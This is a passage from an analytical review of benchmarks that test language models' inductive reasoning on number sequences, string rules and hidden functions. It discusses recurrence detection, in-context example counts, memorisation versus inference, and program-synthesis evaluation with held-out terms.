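Ganeshan reports in the abstract that 89.98% of all sequences fit a recurrence on some prefix but none at full length. That figure is too high because the calculation leaves out the 2,780 sequences that still had a recurrence at 30 terms. With those included, the share is 1,698 out of 4,667, or about 36%. That is still high enough to be a problem for a tester who takes the first few terms of an OEIS entry and assumes that the simplest recurrence gives the official continuation.

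The program looks only for recurrences of order up to 6 and degree up to 4, so these sequences may still have a rule, even a simple one. The primes, for example, have a one-line definition but satisfy no recurrence of this type, whatever its order and degree. According to Ganeshan's formula, the largest recurrences in his class need 43 terms, so even 40 terms can't exclude all of them.

Some recurrences are also much too large for the program to find. Kauers and Koutschan (2023), in *Some D-Finite and Some Possibly D-Finite Sequences in the OEIS*, proved that one sequence, which counts certain permutations, has a recurrence of order 3 and degree 14. Ordinary linear algebra needs at least 60 terms to find it, but the OEIS listed only 29. They cite estimates that about 25% of OEIS sequences satisfy some recurrence with polynomial coefficients. Ganeshan's program, when given 30 terms, found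 one for about 14% of its sample. The samples may differ, but the gap suggests that the program misses a fair number of recurrences.

Errors in the database can have the same effect. In another sequence, Kauers and Koutschan noticed a recurrence with an exception for the 27th term. The OEIS listed that term as 9,168 instead of 9,256. With the correct value, a cubic polynomial gives every term. Ganeshan's program would have found the cubic rule after about 11 terms and wrongly dropped it at the 27th.

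### More examples in the prompt

Additional correct terms can only help a program that solves equations exactly. But a language model has to read them all in one prompt, and long prompts cause problems. Experiments on the effect of adding examples mostly use input-output pairs, because a tester can easily produce hundreds of them.

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. For example, a plus sign might mean multiplication, or every result might be five too high. The models saw up to 512 worked examples and then had to answer a new problem under the same changed rule. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

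| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.4 | 28.5 | 32.7 | – |

The models score almost 20% without examples because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer that often. Most of the improvement comes from the first eight examples. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in the table, gets sharply worse after 128 examples.

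O'Brien and colleagues also told the models the changed rule. GPT-5 scored 83.7% with only the rule, slightly less than with only 512 examples, and 96.4% with both. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with only the rule and 47.2% with only 512 examples. So GPT-4o-mini could often apply a rule that it failed to infer, while GPT-5 did at least as well with many examples as with the rule. Part of the gain between eight and 64 examples probably doesn't reflect ability, because eight random problems may not include the operator that the question uses, and then even a perfect solver would have to guess.

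In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models up to 2,048 examples of a function's inputs and outputs and asked them to predict the output for a new input. The 693 functions came from introductory programming exercises. They argue that some rules need many examples. Three points can't distinguish a circle from a quadratic curve, and a solver would need many more to notice that the curve is cut off at some value. But most models stopped improving at 256 examples or fewer, before the prompts reached their maximum length. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, stayed below 70%.

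To find out why, Yan and colleagues gave five of the models 16 different examples and filled the rest of the prompt with repeats. The models did increasingly better with new examples than with repeats, so they were using the extra information, but the advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. The researchers also compared repeating all 16 examples equally often, which should make each one easy to find, with repeating only one, which makes the other 15 harder to find. The models generally did no better when all 16 were repeated. The researchers conclude that models can find the useful examples but get distracted when they have to combine too many. The experiment is decent evidence that trouble finding examples isn't the cause, but less direct evidence that distraction is.

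Asking for a program didn't remove the limit. As the number of examples rose from 16 to 256, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from about 50% to 55% when it answered directly, but only from 47% to 48% when it first wrote a program to compute the answer.

With 64 examples, the models' accuracy fell only slightly as long as fewer than one in eight had a wrong output. Ganeshan's program, by contrast, would reject the correct recurrence after a single wrong term. The models' tolerance of errors is useful with messy data, but it also means that a model can give the right answer without having checked a rule against every example.

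### When the data are sufficient

When a model fails to find a rule from random examples, it is unclear whether the model reasoned poorly or the prompt contained too little evidence. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using functions that a known algorithm can recover from a limited set of examples. The functions change or delete letters in a string depending on nearby letters. One possible rule is "change *a* to *b* if the letter before it is *b*".

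In one of the three classes of functions they use, each output letter depends on at most k neighbouring input letters. All strings of up to k letters, together with their outputs, are then enough to reconstruct the function. With two letters and k = 2, six pairs are enough to show the rule above:

| Input | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a | b | aa | ab | bb | bb |

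Such a set is called a characteristic sample. Every prompt contains one and states the class of functions, the alphabet and k, so ambiguous data can't explain a failure.

With four letters, k = 4 and three rules, the characteristic sample for this class has 340 pairs, and the prompts contained twice as many. Five of the six models never wrote a set of rules that reproduced every pair, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so for one function in ten. One wrong rule is enough to fail, but o3-mini recovered 73% of the individual rules. With two letters and k = 2, it reproduced every pair for 90% to 100% of the functions. All six models are from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

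When Hua and colleagues enlarged the set of input-output pairs to four or five times the characteristic sample, the share of functions with fully correct output fell almost to zero. Repeating the original pairs to make prompts of similar length lowered the share much less. They conclude that the new examples themselves make the models less accurate, and that a robust inductive reasoner should not behave this way.

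For the class described above, any new input must also be longer than k letters, because the characteristic sample already contains every string up to that length. Several rules can apply within one long string, which makes it harder to see what each rule does. The drop may therefore partly reflect harder examples, not just more of them.

### The identifiability condition

Newer benchmarks explicitly require enough examples to identify the rule. In general terms, the examples identify a rule f within a class if every rule in the class that fits them also gives the same answers as f on the test items. The unquestionable items of the C-test meet a similar requirement, but there the competing rules are those of similar complexity, not those in a stated class.

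Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) apply the condition in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a text-based game in which a model reads accounts of earlier adventures and has to infer what defeats a new opponent. In one task, the required weapon size is the sum of a number for the opponent's class and a number for its role. Suppose a ranger-prophet requires size 4 and a merchant-berserker requires size 2. These opponents share no class or role, so the two observations don't determine the size for a ranger-berserker. If the model also sees that a ranger-berserker requires size 3, a merchant-prophet must require size 4 + 2 − 3 = 3.

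The benchmark therefore requires a chain of shared classes and roles that connects all the examples in this task. Other kinds of rule need other conditions. For example, if one role overrides the usual rule, the examples must show that role with at least two classes, because otherwise the exception could just as well belong to the class.

These conditions exclude competing rules only if they are of the kind the designers have in mind. A table that lists every observed pair and assigns an arbitrary weapon to the missing pair still fits all the examples. Unlike *InductionBench*, the game doesn't specify which kind of rule to look for, so the model still has to choose a sum rather than a table.

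Zheng and colleagues tested whether success depends on having enough examples to identify the rule. They gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B none, a third, two thirds, all or twice the number needed. Their score combines success with how few attempts the model needed. In four of the eight tasks, the score mostly rose until the model had enough examples to identify the rule, then levelled off. This pattern is expected if the models infer the rule, and is harder to explain if they simply benefit from longer prompts.

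In another task, an opponent's class decides whether its role determines the weapon's size or its colour. Scores peaked before the examples gave enough evidence for the rule, then fell. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to copying. If the examples show three different weapons and one is correct, a model that copies one at random succeeds a third of the time, but with six weapons it succeeds only a sixth of the time. The scores followed the calculated success rate of such guessing more closely than the amount of evidence about the rule.

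## Predicting the next term, and recalling a known sequence

In next-term prediction, as in the weapon game, a model can answer correctly without inferring the rule. Its answer may come from the rule, from a pattern in the last few terms, or from a published list it remembers.

### Where a right answer can come from

*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) includes the item 2, 5, 20, 23, 26, 104, 107, 110, 440, 443. The rule is to add 3 twice and then multiply by 4, starting partway through that cycle, so the next number is 446. A solver who simply repeats the last step, adding 3, also gets 446. The two methods first differ one term later, when the rule gives 1,784 and the shortcut gives 449. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got the item wrong before the researchers gave it extra training, so some models miss even the shortcut.

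Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, studied how the same model uses differences between terms. Each prompt had 29 different numbers. The differences between neighbouring numbers looked random at first and then repeated in the same order, so the model could predict the next number by reusing an earlier difference but not by copying an earlier number. The researchers ran the model on the number 100 repeated 29 times and replaced parts of its internal state with those from a real sequence. This raised the probability the model gave to 100 plus the real sequence's next difference. They conclude that the model finds where the latest difference occurred before, retrieves the difference that followed it, and adds that to the last number.

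This experiment is better evidence than the model's score. The model's answers were off by 4.3 on average. The numbers went up to 999, but the differences ranged only from −9 to 9, so repeating the last number would be off by about 5. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the internal test on 100 sequences that the model had continued correctly, so it shows how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often. The model's method is a real but narrow kind of induction, and it would fail on a sequence as simple as doubling.

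A predictor can also assemble the right number from partial regularities, without stating a rule. *IntSeqBERT* (2026) describes a network trained on OEIS sequences that predicts the next term's size, sign and remainders after division by various numbers. A solver then looks for whole numbers that match these predictions. On 10,000 OEIS sequences, given every term but the last, the largest version got the last term exactly right 19.09% of the time, compared with 2.59% for a network that treats numbers as ordinary tokens. The largest version's low score suggests that typical OEIS entries are much harder to continue than the famous ones.

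### Why the format resembles training

Developers train a language model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. Web pages about number sequences list the terms in order, so a next-term question can be almost identical to a prediction the model was trained to make. Tsui (2025), in *NumSeqBench*, objects to the format because such puzzles are common on the web and because a model trained to continue text may pick up short patterns without understanding the function that generates the sequence.

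A model can also predict a sequence without recalling it. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a Transformer trained on no real data, so it could not have memorised sequences from a training text. It learned to predict the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, in which each term depends on whether the pair 11 occurs an even or odd number of times in the binary form of its position. Correlations between pairs of terms don't help to predict this sequence. A coin-flip guess has a loss of one bit per term, but after a million terms the model's loss had fallen to 0.04 bits. On the binary digits of π, its loss stayed at one bit, although a short program can compute them. A language model that continues π correctly has therefore almost certainly recognised it, and has either memorised the digits or can calculate them.

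### Ganeshan's test of three models

Ganeshan divided the 60 sequences in his recognition test into three groups according to whether his recurrence-finding program found a lasting recurrence, replaced an early one, or found one that later failed and could not replace it. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the first 20 terms of each sequence and asked for the next three terms, a formula (or a statement that they had found none), a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and whether they recognised the sequence. Twelve of the 180 calls failed, and he excluded them from the accuracy figures.

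Before the test, he registered the hypothesis that models would be confidently wrong on sequences where no recurrence lasted, but the results refuted it. In the table, a confident error is a wrong continuation given with a confidence of 4 or 5, and the easy sequences are those for which the program found one recurrence and kept it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
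| Reported no formula, no lasting recurrence | 11 of 17 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 19 |
| Mean confidence, no lasting recurrence | 3.18 | 2.45 | 2.68 |
| Confident errors, no lasting recurrence | 2 of 17 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 19 |
| Confident errors, easy sequences | 3 of 17 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Claude's two error rates differ by only one sequence, which is too little to show a real difference. For GPT-4o and Llama, gaps as large as theirs would arise by chance only about once in a hundred tests, so the refutation is fairly strong for those two. Ganeshan considers the models' caution appropriate, but for a sequence like the primes, "none found" would mean only that the model had failed to find a simple rule.

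He explains the confident errors by recall. In his view, the models retrieve the easy sequences from memory instead of inferring a rule, which makes them confident. As evidence, he gives their accuracy on the easy sequences with and without reported recognition:

| Model | All easy sequences | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 20 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
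| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 20 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

Recall may explain Llama's correct answers, but it doesn't explain its confident errors. Llama made 13 of these on the easy sequences, and at least 12 were on sequences it labelled as unrecognised, because it got only one recognised sequence wrong. A more likely explanation is that these sequences look regular, so the model settles on a rule and gets either the rule or the arithmetic wrong. The arithmetic can be hard, since the 23rd term of a sequence that grows like the factorials has 23 digits, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

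### How far reported recognition can be trusted

Llama's five correct answers were all among the six sequences it recognised. If recognition made no difference, that would happen about once in 2,600 tries, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But well-known sequences also tend to have simple rules, and Ganeshan didn't compare recognised and unrecognised sequences of equal difficulty, so some of the gap may come from simplicity instead of memory.

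GPT-4o did slightly worse on sequences it recognised, and Claude solved more than half of those it didn't, but there were only seven of these, so the 95% interval for Claude's true rate runs from about 25% to 84%. The study is decent evidence that one of the three models relied on familiar sequences, but it is too small to support the abstract's general claim that OEIS tests "substantially measure memorisation". All three models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

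Asking a model whether it recognises a sequence does not reliably separate recall from inference. A model may report that it recognises the terms only after working out that they are squares plus one. It may also continue a memorised list without being able to report having seen it.

Testers can look for memorisation in a model's behaviour instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by hiding parts of published questions and checking whether models could fill them in. Across six models, the test flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorised. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a match. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches for hidden answer options, 76.6%, but never recalled a hidden word exactly. For number sequences, a tester could ask for the OEIS catalogue number, which a model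 cannot work out from the terms by induction.

### Asking for later and earlier terms

A model that has the whole rule should apply it correctly anywhere in the sequence. For 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30, the alternating rule also gives the term before 2, which is 1. NumSeqBench tests this with 2,121 questions that ask for the next term, a later one or the previous one. Tsui also included random increasing sequences, for which the right response is to give no number.

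Overall scores were high, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.7%, GPT-4o at 88.0% and Llama 3.1 405B at 85.1%. Tsui ran the test in 2024, before reasoning models were available. Many models that predicted the next term well did much worse on later and previous terms, and some lost almost all their accuracy on previous terms. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the two largest Llama 3.1 models lost the least accuracy. Tsui attributes the drop to a lack of backward examples in training and to the training task, which only runs forwards.

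These drops are hard to explain if the models had inferred the full rule and could use it freely. But finding previous terms also requires reversing the rule, and finding later ones takes more arithmetic, so a model may know the rule and still fail. Tsui's prompt called only for an answer in a fixed format and didn't encourage the models to write out their working, which probably made both tasks harder.

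The results by type of sequence also suggest some recall. Models did relatively well on primes, which are laborious to compute, and Tsui wonders whether they had memorised them. Fibonacci sequences were the hardest type, although the standard one must have appeared many times in every model's training data. Tsui varied the parameters of most functions. If that included the two starting numbers of the Fibonacci sequences, the models could recall the standard sequence better than they could apply its rule to other starting numbers.

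A model could also be accurate and still do poorly at declining to continue random sequences. GPT-4o-mini answered 78.4% of the questions correctly but scored 0.42 out of 1 on a combined measure of how well it did this.

### Languages drawn at random

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) avoids famous sequences by drawing its rules at random. Each rule is a machine with three states that reads strings of the letters a, b and c. Each letter moves the machine to a state, possibly the one it is already in, and a string belongs to the machine's language if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Each prompt gave the model 30 ten-letter strings from one language and the first five letters of a new string, and the model had to add one to five letters to complete a valid string.

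The researchers compared the models with n-gram predictors. An n-gram predictor finds where the last n − 1 letters appear in the examples and predicts the letter that most often followed them. It doesn't keep track of the machine's state, so it can't learn every rule of this kind.

| Predictor | Valid completions |
|---|---|
| 6-gram | 91.7% |
| 4-gram | 89.6% |
| One common ending, whatever the first five letters | 84.7% |
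| 2-gram | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 82.8% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 74.8% |
| Random letters | 53.3% |

A program that tried every three-state machine scored 100%, so the examples contained enough information. The four language models in the table were clearly worse than the 4-gram and longer predictors. They were each tested on only 30 languages, and GPT-5's 95% interval runs from about 72% to 84%, so their order relative to each other is uncertain. A baseline that ignores the start of the string is right 84.7% of the time, so a model could score that high without learning anything about the machine's states.

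In another task, a 0 or 1 after each letter showed whether the string so far belonged to the language, and the model had to predict the last digit. One of the machines treats a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2 and accepts a string if the sum is a multiple of 3. Gupta and colleagues read 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations for this machine, and none mentioned the sum. Most of them noted that the letter a never changes the digit, and about half noted that b or c after a 1 always gives 0. Those two observations are enough to predict the last digit for every string that ends in a (a third of them) and for a third of the rest, or 5/9 in all. A model that used both and guessed on the other strings would have an expected score of 7/9, or 78%, without knowing the rule.

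The researchers conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. One of their own results suggests that this is too strong. On the task with digits, GPT-5 scored 83.6% with no hint but 96.7% when the prompt said that a three-state machine had produced the strings, which equals the score of the program that tried every machine. GPT-5 could evidently reason about such machines but did not look for one without the hint. On the task of completing strings, however, the same hint lowered its score from 77.9% to 66.0%.

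*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on games of rock-paper-scissors. Some players followed a fixed rule, such as copying the opponent's last move. The prompt listed the possible strategies, so the models only had to choose among them. When the models saw the true history before each prediction, DeepSeek's reasoning version predicted 93.3% of next moves correctly, GPT-5 82.5% and DeepSeek's chat version 52.5%, compared with a third for random guessing.

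They also tested sequences built from three letters, in which the probability of each letter depended on up to eight previous ones. Most models used the history when it was one to four letters long but did much worse at eight, while an n-gram estimator's performance stayed fairly stable. Eight letters allow 6,561 possible histories, and the longest prompts had only 2,048 letters, so most histories never appeared. The drop may therefore partly reflect trouble with sparse data rather than with long rules.

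### What each remedy controls for

These studies suggest several ways to make a next-term score more informative. Each weakens one alternative explanation for a right answer but leaves others:

| Change to the test | Explanation it weakens | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Generate new rules | The model remembers the sequence | It may know many similar rules |
| Keep the rule but change the starting values | The model remembers the terms | It may remember the rule |
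| Ask for a later term | A local pattern happens to give the next term | Arithmetic mistakes lower the score |
| Ask for an earlier term | The model recites a list forwards | Some rules are hard to reverse |
| Compare with an n-gram predictor | The model copies short patterns | Part of a rule may be enough to beat it |

Starting the Fibonacci rule from 3 and 10 gives 3, 10, 13, 23, 36, 59. A model can't continue this sequence if it has memorized only the usual Fibonacci numbers, but it can if it has memorized the rule "add the last two". For number sequences, an ordinary n-gram predictor is a weak baseline because most terms never recur. A fairer baseline would look for repeated differences, as Llama 3.1 8B appears to do.

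*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new items automatically, and calculates the chance of an item matching one in a training corpus as below one in a thousand. On its sequence tasks, o3 scored 82.3%, GPT-5 81.7%, GPT-4o 54.3% and Llama 3.3 70B 46.5%, although GPT-5 may have used tools. Recall of exact items can't explain these scores, but the tasks include geometric, Fibonacci-type and prime sequences, so the models had already learned many of the underlying rules. The scoring may also understate the best models' ability. Almost every model, including some of the weakest, followed the answer format on exactly 92% of items, which suggests that something was wrong with the other 8%.

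Testers can also use sequences too recent to be in the training data, as *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* does for half of its coding problems, or binary strings, as SuperARC does. The newest models can continue unpublished sequences, as the strongest ones did with nearly all of the easiest items in C-test ONE.

### Whether recall should count against a model

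One reply is that drawing on known sequences is a legitimate part of induction, which is in line with Hernández-Orallo's acceptance of retrieval from memory. Mathematicians do this when they enter the terms they have into the OEIS to see which known sequence fits. Choosing a familiar rule because it fits the terms still generalizes from particular cases, and the rule can still be wrong, as doubling is for the circle numbers. Srivastava and colleagues likewise count strategies learned from similar problems as genuine learning.

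This reply is convincing for a model that remembers the rule, but much less so for one that remembers only the terms. Someone who recognises the Fibonacci sequence and knows its rule can calculate the 500th term or adapt the rule to new starting numbers, while someone who has only memorised the list has to stop where it ends. A tester can distinguish the two kinds of memory by asking for terms beyond the end of the OEIS entry. Ganeshan asked for the 21st to 23rd terms, which the OEIS usually lists for sequences like these, so his test can't show which kind the models used.

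Whether to exclude recalled sequences also depends on what the score is for. There is no reason to exclude them when measuring how well a model continues sequences in general, including famous ones. But a scientist with new measurements needs to know how well the model does on patterns that nobody has catalogued. For that purpose, Llama's accuracy on the sequences it did not recognise is a better guide than its overall accuracy, even though the sample is small.

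## Answering with a program

A tester can ask the model for a program that produces the sequence, rather than for a single number. If the program keeps giving the right terms beyond any list the model could have memorised, the model almost certainly has a general rule. But it may not have inferred that rule from the terms, because some of these tests also give the model a definition of the sequence.

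### From shown terms to held-out terms

Suppose a tester has ten terms of the sequence that alternates adding one and doubling: 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30, 31, 62, 63. A program synthesis test could then go as follows:

1. The tester shows the model the first seven terms and keeps back the last three.
2. The model writes a function that takes a position n and returns the term at that position.
3. A computer runs the function at positions 0 to 6, usually in an isolated environment and with a time limit. If any result differs from the shown terms, the program doesn't fit the evidence.
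4. The computer runs the function at positions 7, 8 and 9 and compares the results with the held-out terms.

Unlike a single number, the program states the rule exactly, and the tester can run it to generate as many terms as they like. Python does the arithmetic, and does it exactly for whole numbers of any size, so a model with the right rule can't lose the mark through one wrong digit, as it could in Ganeshan's test.

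When a model answers with a program, its score also depends on coding skill. It may infer the rule correctly but be marked wrong because its program counts positions from one instead of zero, or runs too slowly. The obvious recursive program for the Fibonacci numbers calls itself twice for each term, so it makes about 331 million calls to reach position 40, far more than Python can run in a few seconds.

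The fourth step is there to catch lookup-table programs like the one in the first section. This version also has an answer for later positions:

```
def term(n):
    shown = [2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30]
    if n < len(shown):
        return shown[n]
    return shown[-1] + 1
```

The program reproduces all seven shown terms and correctly returns 31 at position 7, but at positions 8 and 9 it returns 31 again instead of 62 and 63. It would pass a test with only one held-out term.

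A program can pass a held-out test even when its rule is wrong. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked each program on a single held-out example. A language model then judged 45.4% of the programs that passed to be wrong after comparing them with the true rules. The model may have misjudged some programs, but the figure is high enough to show that one held-out example is a poor test.

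*The program is still there* (2026), a study of automated program search on OEIS and other sequences, holds out many more terms. It keeps back 20 terms or a quarter of those available, whichever is larger, and excludes sequences with fewer than 40. A long held-out block is especially useful when a search tries huge numbers of programs, because some will fit the shown terms by accident. Even matching every listed term proves little about later ones. *Sequencelib* (2026) describes a self-learning search that found definitions matching 27,987 OEIS sequences, and any of those definitions could still depart from the official rule further on.

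If a test only requires a program to reproduce the data it was given, copying the data is a valid answer. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), 84% to 100% of Llama 3.1 405B's correct programs for audio, DNA and text just repeated the input, compared with 20% for artificial sequences. Some testers tell the model in the prompt not to use lookup tables. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) does this and also scores the program on inputs the model hasn't seen.

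### The OEIS code benchmark

*Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, by O'Malley and colleagues, tests models on 1,000 OEIS sequences. OEIS editors label half of them "easy" and half "hard". Each half contains the 250 oldest sequences with that label and 250 recent ones. For each sequence, the model has to write a Python program that reads n and prints the nth term, using only the standard library. A term earns credit if it is correct, is printed within a time limit of 0.5 or 4 seconds, and doesn't come from a lookup table.

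The prompt in the paper's appendix gives the model the name and comments from the sequence's OEIS entry, but no list of terms. The discussion section contradicts the appendix by stating that the models didn't receive the comments, but they had the name either way. An OEIS name is usually a definition. For example, the name of sequence A380521 specifies the primes p for which a square and a different cube lie between p and the next prime. A model given this name has the rule and only needs to find a fast way to apply it. The benchmark therefore tests deduction and programming, and its scores are not evidence about induction. O'Malley and colleagues describe it as a test of mathematical reasoning and coding.

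A model can write a faulty program even when it is given the rule. The paper compares two programs for A380521 and explains that the one by Llama 405B was too slow. But that program also has a logical error. It looks for a square followed by a cube, so it misses the first term, 7, because the cube 8 comes before the square 9. It would give 23 as the first term, and all its later answers would be wrong too, however long it ran.

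Held-out terms can't expose every lookup table in this benchmark, because a model may have memorized as many terms as the tester checks. O'Malley and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read each program and decide whether it was a lookup table. Its verdicts matched one researcher's in 86% of cases, and in 95% of new cases after they added six judged examples to its prompt. Some cases are debatable, since even a proper Fibonacci program has to store two starting numbers. GPT-4o flagged only 2% to 5% of the strongest models' programs for the recent easy sequences, so its errors could account for many of those flags.

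The check flagged far more programs for the hard sequences. For 19 of the 21 models, the share of flagged programs was higher on the old hard sequences than on the recent ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was 55.0% on the old ones and 37.6% on the recent ones. Old sequences have had longer to spread through training data, so this suggests that models often write down terms they remember. But some of the old sequences leave little alternative. They include Ramsey numbers, which a program could hardly calculate in the four seconds allowed, since ruling out one value for a single term took a massive computer search.

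These are some of the results with the four-second limit. The first four rows are for the recent sequences. The last three, which O'Malley and colleagues report separately, also appear to be for the recent sequences.

| Model | Easy: average score | Hard: average score | Hard: every term right | Hard: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 39.5 | 12.5 | 1.2% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 55.6 | 15.3 | 1.2% | 37.6% |
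| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (2025) | 72.3 | 30.3 | 3.2% | 22.0% |
| o3 (2025) | 73.6 | 29.7 | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 63.8 | 31.7 | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 65.2 | 22.0 | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 35.4 | 5.8 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

These models are all more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The last row is also hard to believe as a measure of ability, because GPT-5 Pro is a more powerful version of GPT-5. Missing answers may explain it. *FindStatBench* (2026), a coding benchmark that supplies a mathematical description and at most five examples, reports that hidden reasoning can use up a model's output allowance before it writes any code. O'Malley and colleagues don't say whether this happened to GPT-5 Pro.

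### Story problems and hidden functions

Each problem in CodeSeq, the dataset from *Code-driven Number Sequence Calculation* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), consists of a short story and two example terms with their positions. A language model writes the story from the sequence's formula or description, so the task isn't quite what the paper describes, which is finding the general term of a sequence from its numbers. To check that the story matches the examples, a second model tries to calculate the two terms from the story and their positions, without seeing them. The researchers then test a solver's program on five to seven other terms from the original sequence.

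The check is a sensible way to remove faulty problems, but it also means that for every problem in the dataset, a model has already worked out terms from the story alone. The two examples may help a solver, but the solver doesn't have to infer the rule from them.

On 200 new problems in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75.7%, o3-mini 73.2% at its high reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-R1 62.2%. Training on CodeSeq raised the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 69.6%. Chen and his co-authors also tested the trained model on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Its score rose from 0% to 0.9%, which they see as a degree of generalisation. That gain is tiny next to the 43 points on CodeSeq, so the model probably learned mostly how to solve CodeSeq's kind of story problem.

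*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to a test of induction because it gives the model no description of the function. It uses 1,114 Python functions from public coding benchmarks and hides their code. For each function, the model starts with ten input-output pairs. It can request outputs for other inputs it chooses, up to 30 pairs in total, and can submit a program up to twice. Automated testing tools then search for an input on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs. If they find one, the model sees it and can revise its program.

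This is more demanding than a fixed set of held-out examples, because the tools search for weak points in the particular program. Wei and colleagues measured the difference on the first program that o3-mini wrote for each problem. Of these programs, 67.6% fitted the ten initial examples but only 38.9% passed the checker, so more than two in five of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong.

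They conclude that ten examples often don't determine the function. That is surely true of some problems, but o3-mini may also have chosen an odd rule when the examples supported a more natural one. And some "wrong" programs differ from the hidden function only in ways that hardly matter. In one case, the model correctly wrote a program to test whether all the items in a list are different. The program failed because the hidden function produces an error for certain types of item and the program did not. After seeing the mismatch, the model rewrote the program to produce the same error.

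o3-mini had the best score of 18 models, solving 52.7% of the problems. When the prompt also included the function's original name, such as `is_palindrome`, it solved 59.5%. Every model did better with the names, by between 5 and 13 percentage points. A name like that largely gives away the rule, so the version without names is the better test of induction. Even there, recall can't be excluded, since the functions come from well-known public collections.

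More recent scores exist only for small open models. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) samples many programs from a model and requests outputs for the inputs that best distinguish between the programs. With ten initial examples, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 29.9% to 41.5%, the highest among the six models tested. In the paper's tests, the program a model rated most probable was correct far less often than that probability implied. A model can therefore settle on a rule before the examples have ruled out the alternatives.

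### Proposing rules in words first

A model can also state possible rules in ordinary language before it writes any code. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues developed this method with GPT-4 in *Hypothesis Search* (2023). For each ARC puzzle, GPT-4 proposed 64 rules in words and then condensed them into eight. It wrote eight programs for each of these, and a computer ran them on the puzzle's examples. If no program fitted every example, GPT-4 received the errors and revised its programs, up to three times. The program that fitted best then produced the answer for the new grid.

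They also tested the method on list functions, in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. For instance, if [10, 3, 39, 93, 93, 3, 10, 39] becomes [93, 39, 10, 3], the rule may be to remove repeats and sort from largest to smallest. They used 100 problems of each type. On the list functions, they wrote one program for each of the 64 rules and skipped the condensing step.

| Method with GPT-4, 2023 | ARC | List functions |
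|---|---|---|
| Give the answer directly | 17% | 31% |
| Write 64 programs and keep the best | 23% | 59% |
| Propose rules in words, then write programs | 30% | 69% |

Most of the improvement on list functions comes from writing programs at all. One reason is that the computer can test programs on the examples and discard those that fail, which it can't do with a direct answer. The benefit of stating the rule in words is less certain, at least on ARC. Without rounds of revision, the full method solved 24% of the puzzles, only one more puzzle than the method that wrote programs without stating rules. That simpler method apparently had no revision rounds, so comparing it with the full method, revisions included, mixes the effect of stating rules with the effect of correcting mistakes.

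Parab and colleagues repeated the method with GPT-4o and compared it with people on 100 list functions. In each of 11 trials per function, the solver saw the earlier examples and had to give the output for a new list. People were right 52.1% of the time. GPT-4o was right 48.7% of the time with hypothesis search and 35.9% when it wrote one program directly.

The researchers describe hypothesis search as comparable to humans, and its average accuracy is close to human accuracy. But the method needed up to 257 calls to GPT-4o per task, and a computer applied its rules without error, whereas people had to apply their own. It also often succeeded without finding the right rule. By the researchers' counts, it produced the correct new list in 3,411 of 5,500 attempts. In 859 of those, a quarter, none of its programs had fitted all the earlier examples, so the program it used must have been wrong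 and happened to work on the new list.

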